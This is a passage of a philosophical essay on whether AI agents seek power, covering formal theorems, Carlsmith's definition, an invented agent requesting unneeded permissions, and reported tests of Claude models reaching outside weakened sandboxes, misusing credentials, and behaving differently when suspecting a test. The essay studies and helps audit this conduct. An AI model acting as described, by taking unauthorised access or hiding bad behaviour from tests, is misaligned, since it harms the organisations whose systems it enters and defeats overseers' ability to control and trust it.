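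Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree, which branches at each choice or chance event, until it reaches a final outcome. Any plan gives each outcome some probability, and he calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, so measuring power this way doesn't require averaging over goals. He then asks what a "random agent" would do. This agent maximises its expected utility, and all we assume about its goals is that it isn't indifferent to everything, that no goal is ruled out, and that it is no more likely to favour one outcome than another.

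In the simplest case, inclusion, one position gives more power than another because it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Suppose one room lets the agent turn a light red or green, and another also allows blue. An agent whose favourite colour is red or green has no reason to prefer either room, while one that prefers blue will choose the second. If each colour is equally likely to be the favourite, and the agent tosses a coin when it has no preference between the rooms, it chooses the second with a probability of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Tarsney's Proposition 1 is that a random agent is always more likely than not, but not certain, to choose the position with more power in this sense.

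A stronger relation, which he calls interiority, holds when a position widens the range of lotteries in every direction. Suppose an unreliable switch gives the colour the agent selects 60 per cent of the time and each of the other two colours 20 per cent. A better switch gives the selected colour 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Any agent that cares about the colour at all will choose the better switch. This holds generally (Proposition 2), so a random agent chooses more power of this kind with probability 1.

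An agent that wants only a red light, and values the other colours at 0, would accept up to a one-in-four chance that the light would never turn red in order to get the better switch, because 3/4 × 0.8 = 0.6. Inclusion supports a weaker conclusion, since the agent that prefers red would accept no risk to get the room with the blue light.

Tarsney thinks inclusion covers some familiar examples if we idealise a little. An agent that survives could do nothing, and so get the same lottery it would have got by being destroyed. An agent that receives free information could ignore it. Neither loses any lotteries, and both usually gain some. But real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so one position seldom includes everything another offers. Even the simple fork is not a case of inclusion, because an agent that goes to the junction gives up D.

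It would be useful to have a ranking that covers such cases. Tarsney's Proposition 5 is that no complete ranking can do the job if we know this little about the agent's goals. His proof works for any number of outcomes, and four are enough to show the idea. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three then have a probability of 1/3 each. In the other position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest with 1/6 each. Compare an agent that is easy to please, because it finds one outcome worthless and values each of the others at 1, with an agent that is hard to please, because it values one outcome at 1 and finds the others worthless:

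| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants the power to avoid a disaster, and the hard-to-please agent wants the power to pursue a prize. We can't say which position a random agent would probably choose without knowing which sort of goal is more common. Even if the positions are equally powerful, an agent drawn from a population that was nearly all easy to please would almost certainly choose the first. The positions do have equal POWER if we draw the four rewards uniformly as before. The lowest reward averages 1/5, the highest averages 4/5 and the total averages 2, so the two positions are worth (2 − 1/5)/3 and (2 + 2 × 4/5)/6, which are both 0.6. That tie comes from how we drew the rewards. Dahl had a similar problem when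 he tried to compare his power over students with the power of the police over parked cars.

Absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is an important exception. An agent that maximises expected utility, whether or not it is easy to please, could never prefer another position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. So his results are more informative about an AI system with a good chance of overwhelming all opposition than about one that has to coexist with rivals of similar strength.

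### Six friends and a pizza

Tarsney also describes a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested different toppings, the rest would defer. Each of them can therefore get any pizza, so by his definition each has absolute power. He uses the example to show that one agent's power need not come at the expense of another's.

If nobody speaks and a pizza with mushrooms and peppers arrives, each of the friends is lucky in Barry's sense. Tarsney's measure doesn't count this luck as power, because the measure depends on the range of pizzas each friend could get, including one with anchovies that she would hate. It also gives Luxembourg's vote no power under the 12-vote rule, because that vote could not change the outcome.

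The measure counts the friends' willingness to defer. This willingness gives each of them a real ability, since she will get anchovies if she asks for them. Morriss would call it ableness, because it depends on her actual circumstances. But it would disappear if one of the others took a firm dislike to anchovies, even though nothing about her had changed, so Dowding's definition would probably give her much less power. The friends couldn't all use their absolute power at once. If one insisted on anchovies and another on a pizza without them, at least one would fail.

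The better measure depends on the purpose. Tarsney's is suited to predicting what an agent will do, which requires knowing what it can get from the people around it as they are. To find out who would win a dispute, we need to know what would happen if the others stopped giving way. An AI system that could get almost anything done because people trusted it would have enormous power by Tarsney's measure but might have very little in a dispute with them. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly a matter of rivalry when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves it to others to work out when gaining power requires taking it from someone else.

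### Dreamland

Thorstad doubts that any of these theorems supports the fear that AI systems would disempower humanity. Part of his case is that an agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it, as with the bank he would not rob. This difference can't arise in Turner and colleagues' model, because the reward function includes everything the agent values. If the agent objected to robbing banks, the states in which it had robbed one would have low rewards. The objection then becomes a question about which reward functions real systems are likely to have, which is outside the scope of the theorem.

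He also points out that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking over the world. These agents seek power only in the sense that they put themselves in a good position to achieve their goals. An agent that wanted to help humanity, save the whales or drink green tea would do that too. An argument that this leads to catastrophe would need to show that the agent's goals require it to take control away from people, or at least that doing so is the best way to keep its options open.

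In his most inventive objection, he replaces the shutdown state with a place called Dreamland. Dreamland contains many states, and the agent can move from any of them to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state could be a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem most goals favour going there. Suppose we replace D in the earlier example with a Dreamland of ten states and again draw the rewards independently. The probability that the best of the thirteen destinations is in Dreamland is then 10/13, or about 77 per cent.

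Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive replies. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then people could remove the danger by offering every agent a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and would value them about equally. But then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, which the argument about shutdown depended on.

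The second reply seems right, and its drawbacks may be smaller than Thorstad suggests. An agent whose goal concerns the outside world has no reason to distinguish one way of counting sheep from another, so Dreamland should count as roughly one option however many states it has. Being switched off should also count as one. The many things the agent could do in the outside world would still count separately, because they affect its goal differently. But this reply assumes that the agent's goals concern the outside world, so Thorstad is right that counting states isn't enough to reach the conclusion.

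### Shuffled values

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about an agent with only one goal from facts about shuffled goals. He imagines an agent that gives being shut down a value of 3 and gives every other state 2 or less. It will shut itself down because it acts on the values it has, even though most shuffles of those values would make it do something else.

Thorstad uses an example about himself to answer the objection that the agent was lucky to end up with those values, and that if we trained many agents, most would have others. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. He would rob her if we swapped the two numbers, but it isn't just luck that he values helping her more. Now add the options of blackmailing her, at −150, and murdering her, at −500. Of the 24 ways to shuffle these four values, 18 would make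 some crime his best option. That is the same proportion as favoured the junction, but it gives us no reason to think that he will probably commit a crime.

This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it. They note that counting shuffles gives each one equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good goal. But they reply that it may still be hard to find a goal that doesn't reward harmful ways of gaining power. Tarsney similarly says he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

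Thorstad's example works because we know a lot about how people acquire values and that most people don't rob old ladies. He expects that a superintelligent system would also learn enough about morality to see that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. He may be right, but that depends on how training works, and it doesn't follow from shuffles being a poor guide to an agent's values. An agent might also understand what people think is right and still give it little weight. Thorstad has shown that the theorem leaves the question open, and settling it will require studying how training gives systems their goals.

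### Free birthday candles

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow warns in *Instrumental Divergence* that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, then every agent is better off with more of it. But every agent is also better off, in the same sense, with birthday candles or the ability to dance the Macarena, provided it gives up nothing to get them. Usefulness in this sense doesn't show that superintelligent machines would seek power, any more than it shows that they would seek candles or learn the dance.

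Defining power as having more options avoids this problem, but more options aren't always worth having. Choosing among them takes longer, and other people may resent those who have them. Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes having something from pursuing it, since the drawbacks of pursuing it may outweigh the benefits of having it.

Tarsney replies that his propositions are simple without being empty. His definitions don't mention the agent's own ends, so we can use them to learn something about agents whose ends we don't know. They also imply that some agents would give something up or take risks for more power, not just accept it when they had nothing to lose. This seems a good answer to the charge of triviality, but it doesn't establish how often real choices have the form that the propositions require.

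Gallow's own results are mixed. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we draw at random. If she makes a single choice between two acts with different consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring her great wealth. If she has three acts, she has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each one. When she makes a series of choices, though, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave her more choices later, which agrees with the junction example. Gallow denies that this amounts to a tendency to seek power in any ordinary sense, or to seek survival or resources. For example, if Sia's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her.

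His results differ from the others partly because he lets Sia care about how she reaches an outcome. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to take time off to seize more computers, even if that would give it more digits in the end. If we count the route as part of the outcome, two different routes never lead to the same outcome. One position then never offers everything that another does, so Tarsney's first two propositions never apply.

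Tarsney accepts that such preferences would make it impossible to be certain what an agent will do. He suggests that they might leave the general tendency in place, because an agent we know nothing about is no more likely to dislike gaining power than to like it. That is reasonable if we know nothing about the agent, but the people who build an AI system know something about how they trained it. If they trained it to dislike gaining power, the two possibilities are no longer equally likely.

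*The Veto Variable* (2026), a recent reply to Gallow, treats the possibility that people will override an agent as a disadvantage to it whatever its goal, so there is no need to average over random goals. It concedes, however, that knowing the direction of an effect without its size gives us "an incentive, not a prediction". The backup power supply shows why the size matters. If it cost 11 instead of 4, it would still save its owner 10 on average, but the owner would be better off without it.

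## An AI agent that takes access it does not need: when is this seeking power?

Companies now use AI agents to write software and do office work, so researchers can observe real systems as well as prove theorems about idealised ones. Tarsney describes the usual arrangement, in which a user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model draws up a plan, and a program carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model. To do anything beyond conversation, the agent needs permissions, such as the right to read a database or send an email. It can hold a permission for years without using it, just as the locksmith can keep her copied key in a drawer.

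### Twelve permissions, four in use

Take an invented example. A chain of garden centres has an AI agent write a stock report every month, and the agent holds twelve permissions:

| How the agent got them | Permissions | Does it use them? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager chose them for the report | Read stock levels, read sales, save files, email the manager | Yes |
| They came with the account by default | Read the staff calendar, add events to it, post in the company chat, read old invoices, edit drafts for the website | No |
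| The agent asked for them | Read the payroll, change prices at the tills, create user accounts | No |

A count of permissions is poor evidence of how much power the agent has, just as a list of tanks is poor evidence of what an army can do. The permission to create accounts probably lets the agent do more than all five default permissions together. An auditor who reports that the agent is seeking power because it uses only a third of its permissions is relying on such a count.

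The count is even worse evidence of seeking. Someone in the IT department set up the account by copying a shop assistant's, so the agent did nothing to get the five defaults. Only the three requests could be power-seeking. The manager approved them without asking what they were for, and the agent didn't explain.

### What "seeks" can mean

The auditor might mean only that the requests raised the agent's power, which we can call seeking by effect. This is the easiest kind to check, because it only requires comparing what the agent could do before and after the requests. Turner and colleagues use "seek" in this sense when they write of actions that seek POWER. But a clerk who takes a senior post only because the new office is nearer her home also gains power, and most people would not say that she sought it.

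Or the auditor might mean that the agent passed over a weaker option that would have served just as well, which we can call seeking by preference. Suppose the company offers one permission to read prices and another to read and change them. Either would do for the report, and the agent picks the broader one. A single choice like this could easily be chance. If the agent faced 20 such pairs and tossed a coin each time, though, the probability that it would pick the broader permission at least 19 times is:

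21 / 2^20 ≈ 0.00002

So 19 out of 20 would be good evidence that something favours the broader option, but that might just be the order of the list. If the form always lists the broader permission first and the agent always ticks the first box, it will pick the broader one every time. Shuffling the order would reveal this.

Finally, the auditor might mean that the agent requested the permissions because of what they would enable it to do. This is seeking by motive, and it can occur without the other two. An agent that asks for payroll access, not knowing that the company has just shut the payroll system down, tries to gain power but gets none. An agent may also want the power that comes with a permission when the company offers no weaker version, and so no equal option for the agent to reject.

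An auditor who wants to know how much damage the agent could do tomorrow can ignore its motive and whether it requested its permissions or had them by default. But to predict whether it will go on collecting permissions, she needs evidence of a preference or a motive, because there is no particular reason to expect an agent that gained power by accident to gain more.

### What Carlsmith's definition requires

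The argument that Thorstad criticises comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith defines misaligned power-seeking as "active efforts" by an AI system to gain and maintain power in ways its designers didn't intend, where these efforts arise from problems with the system's objectives.

The definition requires "active efforts", so an effect alone doesn't count as seeking power. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up. The garden-centre agent's default permissions don't count either, since it made no effort to get them. But the definition also covers maintaining power. If the IT department tried to remove the agent's access to the staff calendar and the agent resisted, that would be an active effort, even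 though it got the access by accident. Removing the default permissions is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether the agent cares about them.

It is less clear whether the effort has to be aimed at power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity only to town A, although its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. He calls this misaligned behaviour, but not power-seeking. It would be power-seeking if the system tried to hack into more computers to work out better ways of supplying town A. Yet such a system might be trying to get the computers only to finish a calculation, not to gain power for its own sake.

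The example counts as power-seeking because Carlsmith defines "power" as, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. Computers and money fit this description, although Kenny would call them vehicles of power. An agent that seeks computers is therefore seeking power, even if it wants them for one job and will use all of them. So Carlsmith's definition seems to be an undemanding version of seeking by motive. The agent has to want the access for what it can do with it, but it needn't want to accumulate options for later. Carlsmith remarks that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes the motive explicit when it restates his premise, describing systems that seek power "in order to achieve their goals".

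Carlsmith's other two conditions are that the behavior is unintended and that it comes from a problem with the agent's objectives. If the manager had told the agent to get whatever access it might want next year, the requests would be intended and so not misaligned, though the agent would still be seeking power in the ordinary sense. If the agent asked for the payroll because it wrongly thought that a stock report had to include staff costs, it would have misunderstood the task, but its objectives might be fine. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to separate problems with objectives from other problems, and he doubts that the distinction is always deep.

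He also distinguishes two standards of safety. A system meets the weaker standard if it doesn't engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input it will actually receive. It meets the stricter one only if no physically possible input would lead it to do so. A system could therefore fail the stricter standard without ever engaging in misaligned power-seeking.

### Four explanations for three requests

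The agent may have asked for access to the payroll, the tills and the user accounts because somebody told it to. For example, its instructions might still include a line from another project requiring it to request full access before starting work.

The agent may also have picked up a habit in training. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Presumably getting a key had always helped during training, so the agent learned to go after keys whether or not it needed them. An agent that did better in training whenever it had more permissions might similarly learn to ask for permissions it doesn't need. Carlsmith allows that a system could come to value power for its own sake in this way, though he focuses on power as a means.

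Thorstad thinks we can learn little about advanced systems from such cases, because any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake. This is some reassurance about gross errors of this kind but less about permissions, since many people can explain why they shouldn't keep every old file and keep them anyway.

In the two remaining explanations, the agent takes the access because it could be useful. The agent may expect to need the payroll figures for this report. Or it may not expect that, and want the permissions because they would help with many jobs it could receive later. Only an agent with this second motive resembles those in Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments.

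All four explanations fit the three requests equally well. To tell them apart, the auditor can change the agent's task, make the access useless and tell the agent so, or attach a cost to each request:

| Explanation | A different task | Useless access | A cost for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Still asks | Still asks | Still asks, unless the instruction allows for cost |
| Habit | Still asks | Still asks | Probably still asks if the cost is small |
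| Expected need in this task | Asks for something else | Stops | Pays up to what the access is worth for this task |
| General usefulness | Still asks | Stops | Pays up to what the access is worth over all the tasks it expects |

For example, the auditor could have the agent plan delivery routes instead. If it still asks to read the payroll, the stock report probably wasn't the reason for its request. She could then have the company close the payroll system. If the agent has been told this and still asks for permission, it is following an instruction or a habit. She can find out which by deleting the instruction and checking whether the requests stop.

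An auditor can test whether an agent wants a permission for later tasks by seeing how long a delay it accepts to get it. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the report will need the payroll, and that having the permission ready would then save 30 minutes. For an agent that cares only about this report, the permission is worth 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes, so it should make a request that takes two minutes but not one that takes five. An agent that expects to write twelve such reports should be willing to spend up to 36 minutes. If the agent accepts a delay of five minutes, the auditor can tell it that another system will take over after this report. If it then stops asking, it was probably planning for later reports.

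The results could still mislead the auditor. A habit can be sensitive to usefulness, as when someone who always carries an umbrella leaves it at home because it is broken. The agent may not believe what she says about the payroll system. More than one explanation may also be true, since a developer may have trained the agent to gather access because access is generally useful. The tests make some explanations much less likely, which is about as much as similar tests of a human employee could do.

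An agent may also take something it has no use for to keep it from others. Carlsmith discusses an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight. The seekers learned to use a ramp to climb over the hiders' walls, and the hiders then learned to drag the ramp into their own room and lock it in place before the seekers could reach it. The hiders didn't need the ramp themselves. Applying the test of changing the goal, we would expect them to stop taking ramps once the seekers left the game. Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much planning these agents were doing, and that nobody was trying to discourage them from taking control of objects.

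### What agents do with access that they find

Recent evaluations of AI agents mostly concern access that an agent can get but is not permitted to use. Developers often run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. The AI company Anthropic tested its Claude models in deliberately weakened sandboxes. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the November 2026 release of one of these models. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.

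O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe an Anthropic evaluation of this kind, in which each scenario gives the model a routine task in a weakened sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help with the task. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), describes 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, with a file, a credential or a simulated internet service as bait. Some tasks stress urgency or ask the model to search for something, but none tells or authorises it to leave the sandbox. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the flawed one to protect real systems. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

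Anthropic separated three kinds of conduct: reaching outside or trying to, using what was there, and using it without reasonable authorisation (misuse). Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, puts misuse at 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5 and between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for the latest models. 杨 gives 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, which came between them. The latest models still reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, and even the lowest of these rates is about 13 times their highest rate of misuse. The figures of 3.1 and 39 per cent are higher than those for misuse, probably because they count a wider range of uses.

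These percentages count use. Suppose a model finds a password outside the sandbox, leaves it alone and finishes the task another way. The 3.1 per cent would not include this case, although the model could now open whatever the password protects. The figure for reaching outside would include it, but that figure also includes failed attempts, which gave the model no access. To conclude that Mythos 5.2 gained power in only 3.1 per cent of scenarios would be to commit the exercise fallacy.

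The design also limits what the results can show about motive. The bait always helps with the task, so a model may take it only to complete the task. A scenario closer to the garden-centre example would offer a password that was useless for the current task but might be useful in a later one. A model that took that password, but left it when told it had expired, would behave as the argument from general usefulness predicts.

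When Anthropic told the models what kind of sandbox they were in, what they could not access, and that they should stop and report if they lacked a permission, they reached outside it 68 to 96 per cent less often. The rate for the newest models fell to about 2 per cent or less. An agent bent on getting more access would be harder to stop, so most of the reaching seems to reflect a loose idea of what was allowed. But the instructions might also have made the models expect someone to check, which would restrain even an agent that badly wanted to get out.

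Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox and added an automatic check on commands before they ran. With all three measures, misuse fell to zero for five models and to 0.1 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't fully know why its newer models behave better than Mythos 5 even without these measures, but suspects that training on tasks with boundaries contributed. It warns that the rates are not estimates of how often such misuse happens in ordinary use.

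Anthropic reported that, in ordinary use, the conduct its monitoring flagged in Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. This is good evidence against a secret long-term project. It is weaker evidence against power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, which doesn't require such a project. The system that runs the grid has none, and an agent that only wants to finish a user's task can still have a reason to take access that nobody gave it.

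### If the agent thinks it is in a test

Pogorelec also reports that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which complicates its results. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

An invented calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are two kinds of model. One never takes access without permission. The other takes it half the time, except when it thinks it is in a test, and then it never does. A researcher runs ten scenarios, and the model in front of her shows restraint in all of them. If the opportunistic kind never recognises a test, the chance that it would pass all ten is:

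0.5^10 ≈ 0.001

If it recognises nine tests in ten, it passes each scenario with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the chance that it passes all ten is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Suppose the researcher initially thought the two kinds were equally likely. After ten passes, the chance that she has the opportunistic kind is about one in a thousand in the first case and 37 per cent in the second, even though she has seen exactly the same behaviour in both.

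None of this shows that a model restrains itself because it suspects a test. It might suspect one and still behave as it would anywhere else, like an honest cashier who knows the shop sometimes sends in inspectors. Researchers can compare what a model does when it voices suspicion with what it does when it doesn't, but it may also have suspicions it doesn't voice.

A mistaken belief about what is real can also make bad behaviour weaker evidence of power-seeking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside partner. According to the test materials, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models did gain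 power over real systems, but their motive is much less clear, because a model that believes a system is simulated isn't trying to gain power over a real one. The evidence of power-seeking is considerably stronger if the models came across signs that the systems were real and carried on regardless.

Anthropic's search for these cases also shows that power is easier to find when it has been used. Anthropic began with about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained the fourth. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This turned up no other cases as serious. The first search selected tests by what the models could do, but the larger one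 relied on traces of what they did, so it would probably have missed a model that had an open connection nobody knew about and never used it.

### Rules about what an agent may hold

The principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in 1975, is a computer security rule that every program and user should have only the permissions their job requires. Under this rule, the garden-centre agent would have four permissions. The rule applies to the company that grants the permissions, so it doesn't depend on the agent's motive and treats the five defaults and the three requests the same way.

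Limits of this kind work whatever the reason for the agent's behaviour. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's point, from its account of how it contains Claude in its own products, that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox if they never enter it. This holds whether the risk comes from a careless user, an attacker or a model with a "creative" idea.

Developers also write rules for the models themselves. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have. It gives the highest priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, including decisions to retrain Claude or shut it down. This rule is mainly about maintaining power. The constitution also asks Claude not to seek power in unauthorised ways, and to be willing to refuse power that it shouldn't have.

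The garden-centre agent would comply with a ban on unauthorised power, since it asked openly and the manager agreed. The request to refuse unsuitable power also applies to power that someone offers. An agent following that request might tell the IT department that it had no use for the staff calendar. But Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document, so it is better evidence of what the company wants than of what Claude will do.

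OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The late-2025 text of its "No other objectives" section tells models not to adopt additional goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power, data or credentials. This rule is about motive. An agent that collected passwords because it wanted them would break the rule, but one that collected them only to finish the user's job might not. A developer who wants to prevent the second case needs a further rule about staying within the access the user has allowed.

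Making rules about acquiring power has practical advantages over waiting to see how an agent uses it. A request for a permission happens at a definite time and leaves a record, unlike a motive. By the time the agent misuses a permission, the damage may be done. The company can quickly refuse permission to create accounts, but removing the agent's access is much harder once it has created fifty accounts that other programs rely on. If Pettit is right that unchecked power dominates people even when it is unused, there is also a moral reason to step in before anyone uses it.

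Training an agent to follow such a rule may be hard. Carlsmith considers a system that has problematic objectives and understands that more power would serve them, but never considers plans for getting it. He thinks such a system is possible, because training will select strongly against any power-seeking that trainers can observe, but he calls the combination "a delicate dance". He doesn't think people who rarely consider murder are a close comparison, because murder would hardly ever help them get what they want. The difficulty is smaller if the agent has come to care about staying within its permissions, since it then doesn't have to overlook a way of getting what it wants. Tarsney points out that if agents tend by default to pursue some goal, it may be hard to be very confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency. That is a reason to combine rules for the agent with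 limits on the access the company gives it, since those limits don't depend on training.

The cost is that the agent becomes less useful. As O’Rahilly and Kaviani put it, each permission makes an agent more useful and also raises the stakes if it makes a mistake. Suppose the company removes the eight unused permissions, and in any month there is one chance in ten that the agent will need each of them. If these needs are independent, the chance that it will need at least one is:

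1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57

The agent will need an average of 0.8 approvals a month, so if each takes half an hour, the company loses 24 minutes a month. Nobody will mind that for a stock report, but half an hour could be far too long for an agent that repairs a hospital's computers at night. Frequent requests also tire people, and a manager who has to approve something every day may stop reading what he approves. The manager in this case approved three requests without reading them.

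If permissions expire when a job is finished, fewer sit unused, but the agent has to make more requests. Expiry doesn't limit influence, which rules about acquisition must also cover if they are to deal with power in general. An agent gains influence just by being good at its work, and a rule against that would defeat the purpose of having the agent. After two years of accurate stock reports, the manager may agree to almost anything the agent suggests, including new prices, and the auditor won't see this influence in the list of permissions.
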